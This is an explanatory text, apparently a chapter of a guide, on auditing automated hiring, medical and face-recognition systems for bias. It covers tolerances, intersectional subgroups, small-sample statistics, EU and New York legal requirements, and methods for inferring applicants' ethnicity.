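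Suppose every CV is strong, borderline or weak. In both groups, 90% of people with strong CVs are qualified, as are 40% of those with borderline CVs and 10% of those with weak ones. The screener uses exactly these percentages as its scores and shortlists only the strong CVs.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong CVs | 400 | 200 |
| Borderline CVs | 100 | 400 |
| Weak CVs | 500 | 400 |
| Qualified people in total | 450 | 380 |
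| Qualified people shortlisted | 360 | 180 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 47% |

Every score is correct, and people with the same kind of CV get the same result. Yet the screener misses more than half of B's qualified applicants, because many of them have borderline CVs. A bigger training set or a better algorithm would not help unless the employer also collected information that could distinguish qualified borderline applicants from unqualified ones.

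To separate this sort of gap from others, Pfohl and colleagues draw causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The graphs state an assumption about how the groups differ, and each assumption predicts which comparison should make the gap disappear. In hiring, four basic patterns would look like this:

| Pattern | How the groups differ | What should remove the gap |
|---|---|---|
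| Covariate shift | The mix of CVs differs, but the same CV means the same thing | Comparing people with similar CVs |
| Label shift | The share of qualified people differs, but their CVs look alike in both groups | Comparing qualified people with each other, and unqualified people with each other |
| Outcome shift | The mix of CVs is the same, but the same CV goes with a different chance of being qualified | Neither of these comparisons |
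| Presentation shift | The share of qualified people is the same, but their CVs look different | Neither of these comparisons |

The example with strong and borderline CVs is covariate shift. The earlier example, with equal error rates and different shares of qualified people, fits label shift. Under label shift, a screener that ignores group membership will have equal error rates even if it predicts badly. A disease that is equally common in men and women but causes different symptoms is an example of presentation shift. Under label shift or presentation shift, a predictor that uses group membership can do better than one that ignores it, although the law may forbid an employer to build a predictor that uses it.

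Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting each group's ordinary results alongside a controlled comparison. In the CV example, the tester could reweight group A to match B's mix of 200 strong, 400 borderline and 400 weak CVs. A's true positive rate would then fall to 47%, the same as B's, which would show that the mix of CVs accounts for the whole gap. If a gap remained, the team would look for other causes, such as CVs that mean different things in different groups.

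They tried the method on US census data, using race and ethnicity as the groups. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the performance gap in predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000. These differences generally did not explain the gap in predicting who had public health insurance, and adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved those predictions for nearly every group. A team that looked only at the raw gaps could not have told these two situations apart.

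### What a control can hide

A controlled comparison can also hide an injustice. Suppose women in a trade have less experience because local employers refused to hire them for years. If the team compares only men and women with equal experience, the gap may vanish, even though the screener still puts women at a disadvantage because of those past refusals. The hospital software that predicted costs is a real example. It would have looked fair in a comparison of patients with similar costs, because unequal spending was the source of its bias.

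Controls are even less informative when they reveal who belongs to which group. If nearly everyone with a certain combination of postcode, school and first language belongs to group B, there is hardly anyone in group A to compare them with. Pfohl and colleagues show that controlling for the details in the data can then account for the best predictor's whole gap, whatever caused it. A team that keeps adding controls may therefore account for a gap without learning what caused it.

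Under covariate shift, a bad model can also pass the controlled comparison. A screener that has learned little about the CVs common in group B can pass because it is equally inaccurate for the few people in A with similar CVs. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and limit their findings to cases where predicting the recorded outcome accurately is a fair goal. They leave open when it is right to control for differences between groups.

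These objections are good reasons to keep looking at the raw gap, but controls are still useful. The raw gap shows how many people lose out, and the controlled gap helps the team find out why. The team should compare the raw gap with its tolerance, and use the controlled gap to choose a remedy. For every control, it should record why the job requires that characteristic and whether both groups had a fair chance to acquire it. For example, a job may require three years of experience with a particular machine, but one group may not have had a fair chance to get that experience. The employer may then decide to offer training instead.

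### Setting the tolerance

Even a fair system will rarely produce a gap of exactly zero, so a test that forbids any gap would fail almost every system. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes a gap that the data can detect from one that is unacceptable. With millions of records, a tester could detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point that matters to nobody. The paper's statistical method tests whether the gap exceeds a tolerance that somebody must choose beforehand.

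A team can choose a tolerance by estimating how many people the gap would affect. Under the fictional employer's provisional five-point tolerance, 50 of its 1,000 older applicants a year could miss a shortlist place they would have had at the other group's rate. The team may decide that it can defend 50, or only 20, which would require a two-point tolerance. For the sepsis alarm, a five-point gap in true positive rates would mean five more missed cases per 100 patients with sepsis. Some of those patients could die, so a hospital should accept only a much smaller gap.

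A tolerance in percentage points can become too loose when few people are selected. If the group selected most often has a selection rate of 32%, a five-point gap leaves the other group at 27%, an impact ratio of 0.84. If the employer later shortlists only 10% of the first group, the same gap would allow a rate of 5% for the other group, a ratio of 0.5. Setting both a maximum gap and a minimum ratio avoids this. The screener that failed the five-point limit for older applicants would also fail a minimum ratio of 0.8, since 25% ÷ 32% is 0.78.

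The tolerance should depend on the harm a gap would cause, not on how much data the team has. If a team accepted gaps of ten points because it could not detect smaller ones, the smallest groups would get the weakest protection simply because they are small. When the test cannot yet show whether the system meets the tolerance, it is better to say so than to loosen the tolerance.

The team should decide how cautiously to apply the tolerance based on the purpose of the test. Tang and colleagues separate formal findings of a violation, where a false accusation is harmful, from early warnings, where missing a real problem is worse. An employer might investigate as soon as the gap looks likely to exceed five points, but demand stronger evidence before accusing its supplier of breaking a contract.

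Roy and colleagues leave it to the institution using a system to decide which violations are unacceptable, but the institution has a conflict of interest. The employer pays for the extra reviews and perhaps the new supplier that a stricter standard requires, while rejected applicants bear most of the harm from a looser one. Statistical expertise does not settle the matter because, as Chouldechova stresses, fairness is a social and ethical concept. The employer should therefore ask for objections to its proposed standard from people it could harm, such as older workers, disabled applicants and staff representatives, before anyone sees the results.

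A named senior manager should then sign the tolerance and publish the reasons for it, including how many people it could affect. If the provider sells the same screener to many employers, it should set its own, stricter limit, because an applicant may meet the same fault at each one. If the employer later wants to loosen its tolerance, it should do so before the next test and explain the change to the people it consulted.

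## How finely to divide people, and why high stakes demand more

A tolerance protects only the groups that the team compares. Suppose the fictional employer breaks down last year's shortlist by sex and ethnicity together:

| | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 4,000 | 1,200 | 30% |
| White women | 4,000 | 1,200 | 30% |
| Black men | 1,000 | 340 | 34% |
| Black women | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

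The screener shortlisted 30.8% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.91. It shortlisted 27% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, and both gaps are within the employer's provisional tolerance of five percentage points. But the screener shortlisted Black women at only 0.59 times the rate of Black men, the group with the highest rate. If it had shortlisted Black women at the same rate as white women, 100 more Black women would have reached the recruiters.

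Neither total shows the problem, because Black men's high rate raises the average for Black applicants and white women outnumber Black women four to one in the total for women.

### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In its example, a system accepts every Black man and every white woman, but no Black women or white men. If the four groups are equally large, the acceptance rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people alike. This can happen without anyone intending it, and Kearns and colleagues found that standard machine-learning methods can produce similar violations on real data.

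The employer can deal with four combinations by listing them all. Ten yes-or-no attributes would give 1,024, and nobody could say in advance which of them mattered. Kearns and colleagues therefore proposed a limit that applies to every group in a large family at once:

share of people in the group × |overall selection rate − group's selection rate| ≤ limit

For Black women, this is 0.1 × (0.294 − 0.20) = 0.0094. Among 10,000 applicants, Black women therefore received 94 fewer places than they would have at the overall rate.

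An algorithm can search for the group with the largest shortfall. It needs only each applicant's protected attributes and the screener's decision, not the CVs or the software. In the employer's case, each rejected applicant would count as +0.294 and each shortlisted applicant as −0.706. The algorithm looks for a simple rule, based on the protected attributes, that picks out the group with the highest total. Black women score 800 × 0.294 − 200 × 0.706 = 94, compared with 70 for all women and 48 for all Black applicants. The search would return Black women even if nobody had thought to test for them. Reversing the signs finds the groups that the screener favours.

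This works because unequal treatment makes decisions partly predictable from the attributes, so a tester can look for it with ordinary prediction software. Kearns and colleagues did this with 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. They also used the search during training, with one algorithm adjusting the system while another looked for the group it currently treated worst. But they proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can find the failing groups in every possible dataset, so a search that finds nothing is reassuring but may have missed a group.

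The search also needs limits on what counts as a group. Every imperfect screener is unfair to "the people it wrongly rejected", and a flexible enough search would always find a group like that. The team should allow only groups it can describe simply, and then confirm any finding on applications the search did not use.

Closing the gaps between broad groups doesn't reliably close those between narrower ones. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments in which common methods for making models fairer often equalised results between groups defined by a single attribute but left substantial gaps between groups defined by a combination of attributes.

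Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out a serious weakness in the formula in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. Because it multiplies the gap by the group's share of the population, it allows larger gaps for smaller groups. With a limit of 0.01, the employer's screener would pass despite its treatment of Black women. It could reject every member of a group of 340 applicants and still pass, since the group's share (0.034) times the gap (0.294) is just under 0.01. A developer could also improve its result by holding fewer records from a badly treated group. The weighting is useful for searching, because the rates of tiny groups vary widely by chance. Once the search has found a group, the team should compare the group's actual gap with the ordinary tolerance.

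### Six ways to divide the results

Groups of people are only one part of granularity. The employer could divide its results in at least six ways:

| Dimension | Example | What a combined figure could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Age as well as sex and ethnicity | A shortfall on an attribute that nobody checked |
| Intersection | Black women | High and low rates that cancel out |
| Context | Job family, site or language of the CV | A fault in the settings for one job |
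| Stage | Parsing, scoring, shortlist, recruiter's review | A loss at one stage that a later stage offsets |
| Cut-off | Shortlists at scores of 60, 70 and 80 | A gap that appears only at some cut-offs |
| Time | Month or software version | A fault that began with an update |

For example, Black women's rate of 20% could be an average of 28% before a software update in July and 12% after it. The annual figure would be correct, but the employer could not tell from it that the screener was now much worse.

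Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, trained a model to read chest X-rays and tested it on 1,757 images. The model ranked patients from healthy to ill about equally well in each racial group. But when they applied the same cut-off to everybody, the share of ill patients it wrongly labelled healthy differed significantly between the groups. Testing only the ranking would have missed this gap, which mattered to patients.

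Context can affect accuracy as much as who the person is. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the National Physical Laboratory, the British measurement institute, tested software that compares passers-by with a police watchlist. The software recognised 93% of the volunteers on the list on one day at Piccadilly Circus and 84% on another day in Oxford Street, a slightly wider range than that between groups defined by ethnicity and sex. *CIFA* (2026), a method for auditing face-analysis software, therefore combines demographic groups with contextual ones.

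### What tests of face recognition found

The field's best-known example of an intersectional failure comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph of their face. The programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women and very few on lighter-skinned men. Those products are now old, and guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, so the study is weak evidence of how well current software identifies people.

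A more recent test concerns software that British police actually use. National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined a program that compares a suspect's photograph with police custody images. The testers photographed 401 volunteers and ran 3,914 searches in which the person was not among about 180,000 reference images. Any match was therefore false. With the threshold for a match set at 0.8, a search for a woman produced a false match 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% for a man. Dividing the results by ethnicity as well changed the picture:

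| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The gap between women and men came mostly from Black women. White women had almost no false matches, and among Asian volunteers the rate was higher for men, although that difference could easily have been due to chance. Figures for ethnicity alone would also be misleading, because the 5.5% average for Black volunteers describes neither Black men nor Black women well.

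The group of Black women had only 60 people. Given the laboratory's standard error of 2.6 percentage points, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the rate for Black men, so the test was large enough to find the problem but not to measure it precisely. It would have been much too small to divide Black women further by age.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match, but the program then found the right person in about 92% of searches instead of 99%. The success rate fell most for Black people, to 87%, compared with 91% for white people and 98% for Asian people. Missed matches matter if the police are trying to identify a missing person, so the tester has to report both false matches and missed matches at every threshold the police might use. Police may also resist a change that reduces the number of matches.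 Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

The people harmed by a false match are those in the database, whom an officer might treat as suspects. How many come from each group depends partly on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches from each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 37% of the top false matches and white men 4%. If the searches instead followed the pattern of police arrests, the shares would be 9% and 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does. A balanced test is still the right way to check whether the program works equally well for each group, but it doesn't show how many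 people from each group the program's mistakes would harm.

### Why high stakes demand finer results

The simplest reason for finer testing is that a benefit to one person does not compensate another. Black men's high selection rate raises the average for Black applicants, but it does not give any Black woman an interview. When the stakes are low, errors can even out for the same person, since someone who gets a bad film recommendation today may get a good one tomorrow. But a rejected applicant may never get another chance at that job. This is a good argument against relying on broad averages, but the team can't use it to decide where to stop dividing groups, because the rate for Black women is also an average. Taken to its limit, it would require fairness to each individual, and Kearns and colleagues note that testing this seems to require stronger assumptions about who deserves which result.

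A biased program does more harm when many organizations use it. Recruiters have different prejudices, so an applicant whom one overlooks may impress another, whereas a shared program makes the same mistake everywhere. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), all British police forces search their national database with the same face-recognition algorithm, about 25,000 times a month. But shared use also makes finer testing easier. If 100 employers use the same screener and each has 50 applicants from a small group, the provider could test it on 5,000 people from that group. Customers may use different settings, so their results would have to be comparable, but the provider cannot claim that a group is too small to test merely because each customer sees few of its members.

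Fine testing also matters more when people cannot easily challenge a decision. Deman adds that the opacity of the system in the Dutch benefits scandal left families unable to understand the decisions or exercise their rights. Even a regulator may not know about a problem. In ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the UK's data-protection regulator said that nobody had previously told the regulator about the bias in the police software, despite its regular contact with the Home Office. The Home Office replies that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match. Such checks could prevent much of the harm, but the laboratory did not test whether they do. A team may rely on appeals and human review instead of finer testing only if it has evidence that they correct mistakes for every group.

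Many causes are local, so a broad figure can mislead the team about the remedy as well as the size of the problem. Suppose half of the Black women applying to the employer seek office jobs, where 34% of them reach the shortlist, and half seek warehouse jobs, where 6% do. The average is 20%, but the fault is in the warehouse screener, so changing the score for every job would be a mistake. Sutariya and Petersen give similar medical examples, in which a model fails on images from a particular machine. Local causes are at least as strong a reason to divide results by context as to divide people into ever smaller groups. If the machine is the cause, the hospital should compare machines first and then check which patients it examines on the faulty one.

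High stakes also change who should bear the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues contrast an optimist, who considers a system fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who considers it unfair until the data show that it performs well enough for every group. Suppose a system must be right for at least 70% of people in each group, and in one group it is right for 30 of the 50 people tested. That is 60%, with an uncertainty range of about 49% to 71%. The optimist passes the system because the true rate could still be 70%. The pessimist would want at least 40 correct results out of 50 before passing it.

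In the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test, only three volunteers had a false alert at the main threshold, even with a watchlist of 180,000 people. This was too few for any difference between groups to be statistically significant, and the laboratory judged the software equitable at that setting. It is good that false alerts are rare (with a watchlist of 18,000, only about one passer-by in 5,700 would cause one), but three cases are almost no evidence about whether they fall equally on different groups. Because the system can lead to a police stop, it would be better to call the result on that question inconclusive.

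The pessimist's rule suits severe harms better, but a team that applied it to every conceivable group could never approve a system, because some groups will always have too few members to prove anything. The team needs another kind of evidence for those groups.

### What the AI Act requires

The law also gives a reason to report results by group, though it leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 10* text requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, as regards the persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Paragraph 4 requires the data to reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting",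 to the extent that the system's purpose requires.

The European Commission's *Article 13*, paragraph 3(b)(v), requires a provider's instructions to its customers to include, "when appropriate", the system's "performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" whom customers will use it to assess. The provider's technical documentation must also cover "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons", under point 3 of the European Commission's *Annex IV*. That point does not repeat "when appropriate", but the annex requires its contents only "as applicable to the relevant AI system". Under point 2(g), the documentation must also include the measures used to assess "potentially discriminatory impacts".

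None of these provisions lists groups, mentions intersections or sets a minimum group size. The qualifiers make sense for high-risk systems that do not assess people, such as a safety component in a machine, but they give little excuse to the provider of a CV screener, a system whose only purpose is to judge people. A provider could still argue that results by sex and by ethnicity are enough, and the text does not clearly rule this out. An employer that wants results for Black women should require them in its contract.

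### New York's list of groups

New York City's rules are much more specific. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* requires the audit to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed taking the categories from a report that employers file with the EEOC. With two sexes and seven categories of race and ethnicity, the audit has 14 intersectional groups.

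Such an audit would reveal the fictional employer's ratio of 0.59 for Black women, but nothing about older or disabled applicants, because the rule does not cover age or disability. The calculations also leave out people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown, although the auditor must say how many there are. In the rule's own example, the calculations include 2,571 people and leave out 250.

The same example shows the difficulty with small groups. Every ratio by sex or by ethnicity alone is at least 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789, just below four-fifths. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in that group. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

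The rule lets an auditor omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must explain the omission and still publish the group's selection rate and number of applicants. This disclosure is sensible, but 2% is a bad threshold because the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people, not their share of the total. If a tool scores 168 applicants, a group of four is above 2%, so the auditor must publish its ratio. With a million applicants, the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 19,000.

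### How far division can go

Dividing people more finely soon leaves few in each cell. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, four age bands and a yes-or-no answer on disability give 2 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 96 cells, so the employer's 10,000 applicants would average about 104 per cell. Dividing them again among ten job families would leave an average of about ten per cell, and in practice many cells would be empty.

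In a cell that small, even an extreme result may not show bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how many rejections a group of a given size needs before the result counts as evidence of bias. The employer's screener rejects 70.6% of all applicants. If it treated everybody alike, the chance that it would reject all eight people in a cell is 0.706⁸, or about 6%, so a tester using the usual 5% limit could not call that result biased. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows that this problem is general, because as groups become smaller, the uncertainty in each gap grows larger than the gap itself. Its measure counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain, so a score of zero may mean either that no gap exists or that the group is too small to show one.

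Testing many cells also causes false alarms. If each of 96 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly fair screener will fail about five of them. Statistical corrections can reduce this number, but they also make real gaps harder to find. The National Physical Laboratory chose not to use a correction for its police tests.

It is hard to say how many attributes a team should combine when it divides people into groups. According to *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025), typical survey categories for religion, race, country of origin and sexual orientation already produce more than a thousand combinations. Himmelreich and colleagues reach 2,592 with a plausible European list that leaves out age. No formula can determine which of these groups deserve attention, but the team can give reasons for its choices. A known mechanism of bias, a history of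 discrimination or a complaint is a better reason to include a group than the presence of its column in the database.

The categories are also open to dispute. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) cites a study of 56 American health institutions that used ten different schemes for recording race and ethnicity. Other studies found that a patient's recorded category could change over time. In the British police test, "Asian" covered people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi origin, and there were no separate results for the 24 volunteers in the "mixed and other" category. A broad category can hide the people at risk. Himmelreich and colleagues mention housing discrimination against Hungarian Roma, who would disappear in a category for all Hungarians. The team should let people describe themselves where possible, fix its categories before seeing the results, and check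 whether a finding holds under a reasonable alternative grouping.

Privacy is perhaps the strongest objection. To test 96 cells, the employer must hold data on ethnicity and disability that an applicant may not want it to have. Small cells can also expose individuals. If the employer publishes that it shortlisted none of its three disabled Black applicants over 50, anyone who knows one of them learns that person's result. The employer can partly address this by showing the small cells only to a restricted team and larger groups to everyone else. But the data could still leak, and the employer should not collect an attribute without a definite plan for using it.

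### Sorting the groups

The team does not have to choose between four groups and 960. It can give different groups different kinds of test, in this order:

1. Before looking at any results, list the groups that could lose out, using the map of the process, equality law, past complaints and the people consulted about the tolerance.
2. For each group on the list, estimate whether there are enough people to detect a gap as large as the tolerance. If so, always report its results, including any that turn out to be inconclusive.
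3. Search the remaining combinations of attributes and contexts for large gaps, and confirm any finding on new data.
4. For listed groups that are too small to measure, use paired tests, which submit the same application twice and change only a cue to the person's identity.

For the fictional employer, the result might look like this:

| Group | Applicants a year | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1,000 | Always reported |
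| Applicants aged 50 or over | 1,000 | Always reported |
| Women aged 50 or over applying for warehouse jobs | 300 | Searched for, because nobody has suggested a specific risk |
| People whose assistive software produces unusual CVs | 50 | Paired cases only |

The search needs a minimum group size and a limit on how many attributes it can combine. Sutariya and Petersen's software lets the user set both. To reduce the number of tests, it compares each group only with people who differ on all of its defining attributes, such as young women with older men. This can miss gaps like the one in the employer's data, where Black women's rate of 20% is ten points below that of white men, their opposite group, but 14 points below that of Black men. The team should therefore also compare any group the search finds with groups that differ from it on only one attribute.

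The team can report the search using the method in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023), which certifies groups for which a system performs adequately and flags those with harmful gaps. If the method neither certifies nor flags a group, the result is inconclusive, and the team should say so rather than count it as a pass. If new data confirm the gap for a flagged group, the team should add that group to the ones it always reports.

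Paired cases cannot replace all the missing data. They can show that the parser gives a lower score to a CV made with assistive software, but not that disabled applicants have had fewer chances to gain the experience the employer wants. The report should still list these groups, with their paired-test results and a note that the groups were too small to calculate a reliable selection rate.

The higher the stakes, the more of this work the team must do. For a tool that only schedules interviews, it may be enough to report results by sex, age and disability and to review complaints. For the screener, the employer should report results for the main intersections and run the search every year. A hospital that uses a sepsis alarm should go further by dividing results by ward and equipment as well as by patient group, pooling data with other hospitals when a group is small, and requiring positive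 evidence that the alarm works for each group on its list. If it cannot get that evidence for a group, doctors should not treat a silent alarm as a sign that a patient from that group is safe.

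## Getting test data and knowing who belongs to which group

The employer could see the shortfall for Black women only because it knew each applicant's sex and ethnicity. Many organisations do not have this information. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that American credit-card and car-loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race but cannot require applicants to state it. CVs rarely mention ethnicity or disability either, so a team usually has to find out who belongs to which group before it can compare results.

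### Four sources of group membership

| Source | Main error | Privacy cost | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' own answers | People who decline may fare differently from those who answer | Moderate, because applicants choose what to give | Regular tests of selection rates |
| Linkage to other records | Some people cannot be matched, and the categories may be out of date | High, because it joins data that people gave for separate purposes | Public bodies with good registers and legal authority to use them |
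| A recruited test panel | Volunteers differ from real applicants | Low, because participants agree to the test | Checking whether the software works for each group |
| Inference from name and address | Wrong guesses can shrink or inflate a gap | High, because it assigns people an ethnicity they never stated | Early warnings, and old records that nobody can label in another way |

Asking applicants is usually the best option. The employer can use a separate form, promise that neither recruiters nor the screener will see the answers, and let people decline. But the results can be wrong if people who decline were shortlisted at a different rate from people who answer. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 Black women answer, and the screener shortlisted 150 of them (25%) but only 50 of the 400 who declined (12.5%). The employer would report a rate of 25% when the true rate is 20%. If the rate among white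 women who answered matched their true rate of 30%, the gap would appear to be five points instead of ten, just within the tolerance.

The employer cannot see this error directly, but it can compare the selection rates of people who answered and people who declined. A large difference is a reason to distrust the results by group. The employer can also give extra weight to respondents who resemble the people who declined, for example in age and type of job, though this corrects only for recorded characteristics.

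Linkage means matching applicants to records that already show which group they belong to. It spares people another form but leaves some of them out. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) matched North Carolina's voter register, which collects self-reported race, to a commercial file with more precise locations. It had to drop 22.1% of the records because race was missing or the match failed. People who have recently moved or changed their name are harder to match, so linkage may lose more people from some groups than from others.

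A test panel consists of people the team recruits for the test, like the 401 volunteers in the British test of police face recognition. The team can recruit extra people from small groups. The employer could ask 50 users of assistive software to submit their real CVs to check whether the parser can read them. It could not use these CVs to estimate a selection rate, because they may be stronger or weaker than those of real applicants.

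### How inference from name and address works

When nobody can ask, testers often guess. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

probability of a group = (group's share of the population × share of the group with that surname × share of the group living in that area) ÷ (the same product, added up over all groups)

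Suppose 20% of a population is Black and 80% is white. Six in every 1,000 Black people and two in every 1,000 white people have a certain surname, and 3% of Black people and 1% of white people live in a certain neighbourhood. Multiplying the three figures for each group gives 0.2 × 0.006 × 0.03 = 0.000036 for Black people and 0.8 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.000016 for white people. The probability that an applicant with that surname from that neighbourhood is Black is 36 ÷ (36 + 16), or 69%. Based on the surname alone, it would be 43%.

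The formula assumes that the census tables describe the people in the test, which may not be true of applicants for a particular job. It also assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a group. As a counterexample, McCartan and colleagues note that Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, reduce this problem by adding voter-register data on where surnames occur.

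In North Carolina, the method's best guess was right for about 80% of voters when it used the most precise locations. That is only about 9 percentage points better than guessing "white" for everyone, since 71% of the voters were white. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which discusses using the method for LinkedIn members, reports that it works less well for younger people. The method's six categories can miss narrower groups that face distinct disadvantages, and surnames can't be used to identify disability.

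### How wrong guesses distort a gap

Testers use the probabilities in two ways. Thresholding puts each person in the group whose probability exceeds a set level, such as 50%, and leaves out anyone with no group above that level. Weighting divides each person between groups, so someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group A and a 30% chance of belonging to group B counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B.

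Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 points. A tester who knows only the addresses and uses thresholding assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B, and so measures a gap of 100 points. Weighting gives the correct gap of 40 points because the lender treats A and B alike within each neighbourhood.

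Now suppose a screener ignores neighbourhood but shortlists 40% of A and 20% of B. It shortlists 28 + 6 = 34 people in the rich neighbourhood and 12 + 14 = 26 in the poor one. Thresholding gives rates of 34% for A and 26% for B, a gap of eight points. Weighting gives 0.7 × 34 + 0.3 × 26 = 31.6% for A and 0.3 × 34 + 0.7 × 26 = 28.4% for B.

| | True gap | Gap by thresholding | Gap by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
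| Lender that decides by neighbourhood | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Screener that marks down group B everywhere | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

With weighting, the screener would pass a test with a five-point tolerance even though it shortlists people from B at half the rate of people from A. This is because averaging over neighbours hides most of a bias that depends on the person rather than the address.

Both kinds of distortion occur in real data. American regulators used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and critics said the method exaggerated disparities. Chen and colleagues checked a similar method, based on location alone, against about 17 million mortgage applications in which people had stated their race. Thresholding overstated the gaps and weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of unclassified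 applicants from 6.5% to 63%.

In North Carolina, however, both methods understated the gap. The share of voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and thresholding gave 32.5. A team therefore cannot assume thresholding errs in a known direction.

McCartan and colleagues' own method, BIRDiE, came much closer, at 48.5 points. It compares people with different surnames in the same area and uses the differences in their outcomes to estimate the effect of race. This works only if surname makes no difference to the outcome among people who share the same race, area and other recorded characteristics. A screener that reads names may break that assumption, and the employer may be testing for that fault. For credit approval, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit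 Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) also proposes replacing weighting, not just improving the guesses about race.

Weighting can give the right answer for software if the model that guesses race uses every input that the software uses. Chen and colleagues point out that the inputs then fully determine the decision, so knowing race adds no further information about it. To build such a model, though, the employer would need many CVs from people whose ethnicity it already knew. It is more practical to ask a sample of applicants for their ethnicity and check the inferred gap against their answers. Without such a check, a large inferred gap is a good reason to investigate, but a small one is not enough to conclude that the screener is unbiased.

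### What Article 4a allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Disability usually counts as health data. Sex and age are not special categories, so the employer can analyse them under the ordinary rules.

The AI Act originally made an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. The exception supported a duty that van Bekkum (2024) describes in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*: these providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for bias and take measures to correct it. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council deleted Article 10(5) and inserted Article 4a, which extends the exception to more organisations:

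| Who | When they may use special categories of data | Duty to look for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | When strictly necessary to detect and correct bias under Article 10 | Yes, under Article 10(2)(f) and (g) |
| Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI | When strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination | None created by paragraph 2 of Article 4a |

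All of them must meet six conditions, in addition to the GDPR's other rules:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- (b) Technical limits prevent re-use of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- (c) Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
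- (d) No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- (e) The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- (f) Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The employer is a deployer, so paragraph 2 allows but does not require it to collect ethnicity data for a bias test. The employer could not justify using ethnicity data to test the claim about older applicants, because age data is enough. It has a much better case for using ethnicity data to measure Black women's selection rate, which cannot be measured with invented CVs. Condition (d) appears to prevent the employer from sending applicants' ethnicity to the software company. The company could instead supply test software for the employer to run, and receive only totals for groups large enough to protect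 individuals.

High-risk providers may use the exception to prepare before their duty to examine bias takes effect, according to recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendment. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises the change as creating no obligation to detect bias. That is correct for paragraph 2, but it does not exempt high-risk providers from the examination that Article 10 requires.

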